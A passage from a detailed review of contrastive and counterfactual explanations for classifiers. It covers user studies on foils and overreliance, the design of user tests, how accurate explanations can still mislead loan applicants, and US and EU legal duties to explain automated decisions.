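| Own choice as foil | 0.43 | 0.59 |
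| Predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Guessing would give 0.14. The predicted-foil group scored 8 percentage points higher than the one-sided group, or 0.4 of a question out of five (0.35 standard deviations, p = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons). One-sided explanations did not produce significantly more learning than no AI.

The comparison between predicted and random foils matters most for anyone choosing a foil, because the two groups' explanations differed only in the alternative. The predicted-foil group was 6 points ahead, but the p-value was 0.09, so this is only suggestive evidence that the choice of foil matters. The random-foil group was just 2 points ahead of the one-sided group, so if the predicted foil's advantage is real, it seems to come mostly from naming the right alternative rather than from naming any alternative at all.

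Buçinca and colleagues think the gap could be larger in other domains, such as medicine, because a random treatment could be absurd, whereas even a random exercise usually suits some of a person's goals. They also expect predictions tailored to each person to work better than one model of the average person, because people's choices varied a lot. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been tested.

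Participants whose own choices were used as foils learned no more than those who saw a predicted foil, even though a person's own choice should be the ideal foil. One possible reason is that people whose choice matched the AI's got a one-sided explanation instead. The own-choice group also felt less competent and less free to decide than the predicted-foil group. Asking users for their foil therefore has a drawback, at least when the explanation is presented as a criticism of their choice.

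The experiment used one task and online workers, and it measured learning within a single session. The task involved many facts that people could learn, such as which exercises improve flexibility, and Buçinca and colleagues expect smaller gains in tasks like hiring. The benefit also varied between people. Among those shown explanations with predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing views got 52 percent right afterwards, compared with 42 percent for those who scored low.

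The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20 percent, but only from the groups that worked with AI. This may exaggerate the advantage of AI help over working alone, though it doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to help most when there are many classes, because the foil is less obvious than with two.

### Following wrong advice

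Overreliance means following a recommendation that is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues made their simulated AI wrong in 4 of the 14 tasks. In those tasks, people with the AI chose the correct exercise 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people without it. Contrastive explanations didn't reduce overreliance, since people in every group followed the wrong advice in 54 to 59 percent of their answers.

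This result is weaker evidence about contrasts than it appears. When the AI was wrong, the researchers had it recommend the most popular wrong answer and used the second most popular one as the predicted foil, so someone who compared the two carefully would still have chosen a wrong exercise. The outcome might have been different with a correct foil, as when a classifier's runner-up is the right class. The fall from 29 to 14 percent is clearer evidence of harm than the overreliance figures, which also include people who would have picked the popular wrong answer anyway.

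Participants who saw one-sided explanations, predicted foils or their own choice as the foil got between 56 and 58 percent right overall. The AI alone was right 71 percent of the time, so they would have done better by following it every time. A general warning that made people more sceptical would not have solved the problem, because an explanation has to help them tell good advice from bad.

Earlier research had found that people follow wrong advice less often if they make their own decision first, but the group that did so here followed it no less often than the others. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an argument against a person's own choice is more persuasive than a general argument for the AI's choice, which would cancel the benefit of deciding first. People in the insulin experiment also tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong, whether they saw rules or examples.

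*Selective Explanations* (2023) used people's own input to select which parts of a text classifier's explanation to show. Participants consistently felt they understood the classifier better, but the effect on overreliance was more mixed.

An explanation may be more likely to expose an error if it includes something the reader can check. If the bank tells B it refused her because of a missed payment, and she knows she never missed one, she can contest the decision. A loan officer who sees only "poor payment record" may find that reason convincing even if the record is wrong.

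### How many conditions people can use

Explanations with a guarantee can be long, like the earlier ones for neural networks that required 19 features to stay the same. None of the user studies above tested explanations like these. Warren and colleagues changed one feature at a time, and the scores behind the exercise explanations were plain sums, so no feature's effect depended on another feature.

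Evidence on how the length of an explanation affects readers is limited. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which people applied increasingly complex rules. Participants took longer and found the task harder, but their accuracy hardly fell. This suggests that readers can cope with somewhat longer rules if they have time, and that measuring only accuracy can miss the extra effort.

In another cited study, people judged the concreteness, relevance and coherence of counterfactuals that changed different numbers of features. They seemed to prefer three or four changes, which is more than the better search methods usually make. But this preference doesn't show that people can remember or act on that many changes. An applicant who has to make the changes would probably prefer fewer.

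How well people use rules also depends on the question they are asked. People with a set of rules in front of them were good at predicting a decision from a complete list of features, but slower and less accurate when asked whether changing one feature would alter the decision. Both questions can be answered from the rules, but the second requires applying them twice and comparing the results. An applicant usually has the second kind of question, so a bank that has found a sufficient combination of features should also tell her what would change the decision.

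When an explanation cites a combination of features, the word "and" may be more of a problem than length. If a letter tells an applicant that he would have got the loan with a steady income and a clean record, he might think that each would help on its own. It would be safer to add that he needs both.

### Preferring an explanation without learning from it

In the alcohol study, people who got counterfactual explanations were more satisfied than those who got causal ones, scoring 27.8 versus 22.8 on a scale from 8 to 40. They also trusted the app more (26.2 versus 20.2), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted its answers. The control group, which got no explanations, scored between the two, at 25.9 for satisfaction and 23.1 for trust.

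In the insulin experiment, too, people who saw rules reported a better understanding of the app than people who saw no explanation, but they were no better at predicting its advice. Hong and Roth's volunteers likewise became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, but their accuracy barely changed.

Kölmel and colleagues found a split in the other direction. Students with fixed settings rated their own understanding at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for those with sliders, although the two groups' test scores were about the same. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people who see less of a system more easily overestimate how well they understand it. The sliders may also have made students aware of how much they hadn't tested.

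Buçinca and colleagues compared each participant's opinions with their results. How much people learned did not correlate with how competent they felt. People who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, were more accurate (a correlation of 0.26) but also overrelied on it more (0.22). People who trusted the AI may have followed it more often, which would explain both correlations, since the AI was usually right but sometimes wrong. A high trust score is therefore not evidence that an explanation works, because it can come from following bad advice as well as good.

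People's satisfaction with an explanation still matters, since they may ignore one they dislike. But measuring satisfaction can't replace testing what they can do with the explanation.

### Designing a sound user test

A test should start with the decision that the explanation is supposed to improve. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its letters help applicants understand what to change. Participants could read about A's refusal and an explanation that he needed both a steady income and a clean record. They would then predict the decisions for new applicants, with "can't tell" as an option.

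| The new applicant has | Classifier's decision | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Only a steady income | refuse | "Approve" means the reader thinks one of the two is enough |
| Only a clean record | refuse | "Approve" means the same |
| Both of these, but no guarantor | approve | "Refuse" means the reader missed the main point |
| Only a guarantor | approve | "Refuse" means the reader thinks there is no other way to get a loan |

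The third question alone would be a poor test, because someone who thought either feature was enough would also answer it correctly. The explanation doesn't cover the fourth, so a careful reader should answer "can't tell". The mix of questions also matters because the classifier approves five of the eight possible applicants, so a person who always answered "approve" would score 62.5 percent on the full table.

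What a study can show depends on its comparison groups. One group should see the same cases and decisions without explanations, since people learn from examples alone. Another should get ordinary explanations that are about as long and as informative, or the study may only show that more information helps. A study that tests a method for choosing foils also needs a third group, which gets explanations in the same format but with random foils. Researchers should first check that all the explanations are true of the classifier, unless they want to measure the effect of false ones.

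If people will use the classifier's advice, the test must include wrong advice, and in some of those cases the foil should be the correct class. The effect on reliance is then

share who give the AI's wrong answer with its advice − share who give the same answer without it

The second share removes people who would have made the mistake anyway. Researchers should also report how often people accept correct advice, because someone who rejects all advice avoids overreliance but gets no benefit.

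The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two equal groups, a standard approximation is

n per group = 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. This gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting the effect of 0.35 between predicted foils and one-sided explanations takes about 130 people per group. The difference between predicted and random foils was 0.26, which takes about 240. A test of each person's ability beforehand can reduce these numbers, while correcting for several comparisons increases them. Asking each person more questions makes the scores more precise, but 40 answers from one person don't count as 40 participants.

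Researchers should choose the main outcome and the rules for excluding participants before they see results, and apply the same rules to every group. Participants should resemble the eventual readers, so researchers should test letters to applicants on people without training in machine learning, and a tool for loan officers on loan officers. If the study aims to measure learning, participants should return after a few weeks and decide new cases without the classifier.

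## When an accurate explanation still misleads

The bank could give applicant A any of four true explanations for refusing him, but each would leave out something he might want to know.

| What the bank writes | Form | What A doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| "We would have approved you with a guarantor." | Change set | A steady income and a clean record would also have been enough |
| "We would have approved you with a steady income and a clean record." | Change set | A guarantor alone would have been enough |
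| "We refuse anyone who has neither a guarantor nor a steady income." | Sufficient combination | His payment record also stands in his way |
| "We refuse anyone who has neither a guarantor nor a clean record." | Sufficient combination | His lack of a steady income also stands in his way |

### Who chooses among true explanations

If the bank earned a fee for arranging guarantors, it would have a reason to send the first letter, and the letter would still pass any faithfulness test. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that any explanation that names some features and omits others gives the decision maker this kind of power to serve its own interests. In one of their examples, a borrower wants a loan only if the interest rate is low. The lender tells her that she could get a loan by earning more, but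 not that this loan would have a high rate. She may conclude that no lower-rate loan is available, when she might have got one by reducing her debt. There are at least three possible outcomes (no loan, a high-rate loan and a low-rate loan), and the lender has chosen the high-rate loan as the foil, although she wants the low-rate one.

The choice can also hide discrimination. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* defines a decision as biased if changing only protected features, such as sex or race, could alter it. This holds exactly when at least one change set contains only protected features. The refusal of Alice, the employed applicant who rents her home, is biased in this sense, and a lender who mentions only property hides that bias.

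A sufficient combination would reveal this bias, because it must include at least one feature from every change set. Alice's only sufficient combination contains her sex and her lack of property. An auditor who finds one sufficient combination without protected features can therefore rule out this kind of bias for that decision. The classifier could still discriminate through a substitute for a protected feature, such as an applicant's address.

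The simplest remedy is to tell A about both of his change sets. But larger classifiers can have thousands of equally close counterfactuals for one decision, so someone still has to choose which to report. The bank could avoid choosing by reporting only the features that all the sufficient combinations share, but sometimes they share none. For example, an applicant with all three features has two sufficient combinations, the guarantor alone and income with record, and no feature is in both. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* describes a similar trade-off between necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be numerous.

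Telling applicants more also has a drawback for the bank. An extra qualification never hurts an applicant under this classifier, so A's two change sets reveal the entire lending rule. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist offering many explanations or interactive tools for this reason. They want lenders to disclose, at a minimum, how explanations are generated. They also suggest a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's duty to a client, to choose explanations in the applicant's interest. Disclosure seems easier to enforce, but A would probably need expert help to notice that the bank's method favours guarantors.

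### Counterfactuals with no real cases behind them

A classifier assigns a class to every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, where its decision may be an accident of training. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a random forest of three decision trees, trained on toy data with a red and a blue class. The forest classified 98 percent of new cases correctly, but it also classified a small pocket of inputs as red even though the pocket contained no red training examples. A search for the nearest red counterfactual could easily end in that pocket.

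Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if it is connected to real data. There must be a training example a that the classifier correctly puts in the same class as the counterfactual e, and a continuous path h between them on which the class never changes:

h(0) = a, h(1) = e, and f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t from 0 to 1

A program can't test every point on a path, so it looks for a chain of sampled points that are all in the same class, each close to the next. To measure the risk around an input, it samples the region out to the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. It then groups the sampled counterfactuals into chains. If a chain doesn't reach a training example, the program widens the region and tries again.

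The table shows how many inputs had any unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The last column gives the share of justified results from three search methods, including Growing Spheres, for risky inputs only. An input is risky if at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

| Data and classifier | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Justified results for risky inputs: HCLS / Growing Spheres / LORE |
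|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63% / 63% / 70% |
| Half-moons (toy data), random forest | 37% | 83% / 67% / 83% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 86% / 84% / 100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector classifier | 29% | 95% / 93% / 100% |
| Re-arrest, random forest | 81% | 94% / 94% / 98% |

Current methods are vulnerable to the problem, as Laugel and colleagues conclude, but users would encounter it less often than the first column suggests. For re-arrest, 81 percent of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, yet the methods returned one for only 2 to 6 percent of the risky inputs. LORE, which changes as few features as possible, did best. The researchers suggest that HCLS and LORE do better than Growing Spheres because they may move further from the original input and so be more likely to avoid a pocket.

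An unjustified counterfactual can still be valid. An applicant who matched it exactly would get the loan, but one who earned slightly more than the letter recommended might fall outside the pocket and be refused again. The problem is more serious for a doctor, because no known patient supports the comparison. A developer would want to find such pockets to remove them.

When a counterfactual is used as advice, the safest remedy is to return a real training case, or to reject any counterfactual that isn't connected to one by a chain. Both require the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. The bank could also use a classifier without isolated pockets, such as logistic regression. The procedure for measuring the risk was designed for tables with few features, so these results provide little evidence about images or text.

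### Advice that expires

Suppose B reads in her letter that a clean record would get her the loan. Clearing her record could take a year, and by then the bank may have a different classifier. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, for example after a recession. Explanations can also force a lender to retrain, because the data change when many applicants follow the same advice.

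The additive version of the loan rule gives one point each for income and record, and two for a guarantor. If retraining raises the cut-off from two points to three, a guarantor alone would no longer be enough, nor would income and record together.

| Advice | Points afterwards | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gets a clean record | 2 | approve | refuse |
| B finds a guarantor | 3 | approve | approve |
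| A finds a guarantor | 2 | approve | refuse |
| A gets a steady income and a clean record | 2 | approve | refuse |
| A finds a guarantor and gets a clean record | 3 | approve | approve |

For B, finding a guarantor is the safer choice. Neither of A's minimal changes works under the new classifier, and the advice that does work includes a step the old classifier didn't require. The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it often lies just across the decision boundary, where a slight shift can reverse the decision.

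Research on robust counterfactuals tries to solve this problem. The usual approach is to look for an altered input that gets the desired class from a range of plausible future classifiers as well as the current one. This generally requires a larger change, as it does for A. It also protects only against changes within the chosen range, so it wouldn't protect A if the bank adopted an entirely new policy.

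Wachter and colleagues propose a legal remedy: treating a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended changes, the lender has to approve her, whatever the new classifier decides. The lender then bears the risk of having to make a loan it now considers unsafe. An expiry date on the letter would limit that risk, and B would know how long she can rely on the advice. The explanation of her original refusal stays true because it describes the classifier the lender used at the time.

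### Classifiers built to look fair

A developer can also build a classifier whose counterfactuals mislead. Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that counterfactuals can make it look equally hard for two groups to reverse a refusal when it is actually much easier for one of them. Checking the counterfactuals one by one doesn't expose this, because each can be valid even if the search missed easier changes available to that group.

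An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on the developer's search method or settings. For a small classifier, a solver can prove which change involves the fewest features for each applicant. For a larger one, the auditor can run several search methods and compare the easiest change any of them finds for each group. It also makes sense to compare the groups' approval rates, which don't depend on the explanations.

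### Facts about the classifier and facts about the world

A counterfactual describes what would change a classifier's output, but readers may think it also describes what would change the outcome being predicted. For example, a classifier might predict a higher salary for someone who rents a penthouse, even though renting one wouldn't raise their salary.

People are prone to this mistake because they often use counterfactuals to judge causes. In one study, people read about a runner who lost a race after taking a painkiller that causes fatigue. They blamed the painkiller more if they knew of an alternative without this side effect.

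Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested the effect with 93 people who imagined advising a friend, Tom, on how to increase his salary. They considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. There were three groups:

- The control group read nothing about AI.
- The prediction group read that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
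- The explanation group read the same, plus a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Everyone then rated how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom for increasing his salary. The explanation group gave stronger recommendations than the other two groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), which did not differ significantly from each other. But the explanation group didn't rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than the prediction group did. This suggests that the counterfactuals mainly changed people's beliefs about causes.

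The effect was small, and it wasn't significant for education and employment sector, which people already considered good ways to earn more. The explanation group also had more information, because the counterfactuals showed them that each factor pushed the prediction upwards. The groups gave similar ratings for prediction, which suggests that the extra information doesn't fully explain the effect, but with about 31 people per group, the study could have missed a real difference in those ratings.

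Tešić and Hahn then tried a correction with 271 new participants. Half of them read a note about the difference between correlation and causation. The explanation group's note said that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe these correlations rather than the actual causes of a higher salary. Participants saw a reminder of the note before answering the questions.

Without the note, the explanation group again gave the strongest recommendations. The note significantly weakened them (p = 0.01), to about the level of the group that saw only the prediction. But it may not have removed the whole effect of the AI system, because this time that group also gave stronger recommendations than the control group (p = 0.02).

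A note of this kind takes almost no effort to add, so there is a good case for including one. It may work less well as a single line in a long letter than it did with reminders. Tešić and Hahn also suggest, but haven't tested, that explanations combining several factors could affect causal beliefs less than their one-factor explanations did.

The mistake matters most when a classifier predicts something that it doesn't control. If B clears her record, the bank's classifier approves her, so the advice works even if a clean record doesn't make her more likely to repay. But a patient who changes a feature that is only correlated with heart disease may lower the predicted risk without lowering the actual risk.

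### What the advice assumes about a person's life

Even when a change would lead to the decision the applicant wants, the advice assumes that she can make it without changing anything else. Barocas and colleagues point out that people change features only through actions, such as switching jobs, and that one action can affect several features.

They illustrate this with a classifier that uses income and length of employment. Suppose it adds the applicant's income in thousands of pounds to three times her years in her current job, and approves the loan if the total is at least 48. An applicant who earns £38,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 44. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £42,000.

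| What she does | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns more in the same job immediately | £42,000 | 2 | 48 | approve |
| Moves to a better-paid job | £44,000 | 0 | 44 | refuse |
| Waits a year and gets a small raise | £39,000 | 3 | 48 | approve |

If she moves to the better-paid job, she earns more than the letter requires but still doesn't get the loan. If she waits, she needs only a quarter of the recommended raise. The letter didn't mention length of employment, so she had no reason to think changing jobs could be a problem.

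One remedy is to state what has to stay the same, as conjunctive counterfactuals do. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) also recommends counterfactual explanations that specify which other variables keep their values. The applicant would then know to avoid changing jobs, but she wouldn't know that waiting a year might be easier. To tell her that, the bank needs a model of how actions affect features, including how long those actions take.

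Advice on getting a loan can also conflict with the rest of a person's life. Barocas and colleagues mention someone who wants to change jobs to get better health insurance. Staying in his current job just to increase his length of employment might be a mistake. But a higher income has benefits beyond the loan, so it may be worth pursuing even if another change would be easier.

People may also miss the exact target. Suppose a classifier favours applicants who have been in their job for two to four years over those with five or more. Someone who follows advice to stay longer could overshoot. A lender can prevent this by using a monotonic classifier.

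The bank could tailor its advice by collecting information about applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because explanations meant to give people more control would require them to give up their privacy. If the bank offers several options instead, applicants can use what they know about their own lives without disclosing it. Another suggestion is to collect data on which steps earlier applicants took to get a loan. Such data would be valuable because the paper relies on argument and invented examples, and doesn't measure how often such advice fails.

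### What the law requires people to be told

Legal duties to explain decisions cover only some of these problems. In the United States, the duty to give principal reasons comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The text quoted in the forum thread *Reg B Adverse Action* requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, the regulation doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but Barocas and colleagues report that lenders usually give no more than four.

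A principal reason need not be a counterfactual. One method in the official commentary compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. Under the additive loan rule, applicants who pass with exactly two points have either a guarantor alone or both an income and a clean record. If these two groups are equally common, the averages are half a point for income, half a point for the record and one point for the guarantor. A has no points, so his largest shortfall is for the guarantor, and his shortfalls for income and record tie for second.

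The bank could therefore list all three as reasons. The list would be accurate, but A couldn't learn from it that a guarantor alone would be enough, or that income and record would help only if both improved. B's list would contain her record and her missing guarantor, without showing that fixing either one would get her the loan. The commentary doesn't even require the lender to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

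The CFPB had also issued guidance on how the rule applies to AI. A 2022 circular covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and the CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). A later circular, published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), covered lenders who use AI but choose reasons from a sample form even when those reasons are inaccurate. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (Forvis Mazars, 2025) lists this circular as withdrawn too. The withdrawals didn't change the wording of the regulation. Barocas and colleagues note that the official interpretation requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal.

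European law comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

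The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough. The Court added that telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. The ruling allows counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them.

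A bare counterfactual may still fall short, because the Court also requires the explanation to show which of the person's data the system used. If the bank tells B only that a clean record would have been enough, she doesn't learn that it also used her income. A conjunctive counterfactual would show her this and help her contest the decision, which is the main purpose of the right.

Companies can't refuse just because the information is a trade secret. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. The judgment concerns fully automated decisions and interprets the GDPR as it stood in February 2025.

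Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

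It is less clear when this right starts to apply. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 gives individuals a right and is not one of the technical requirements for these systems, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so it is uncertain whether the delay affects it. A cautious lender would act as if the right already applied. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* also reports a grace period for the separate duty to inform people about the use of such systems. Until that duty applies, some people may not know that a system was used, so they may not ask about it.

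Under Article 86, the person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A counterfactual could explain to A why the classifier recommended a refusal, but the bank would also have to tell him what the loan officer did with that recommendation.
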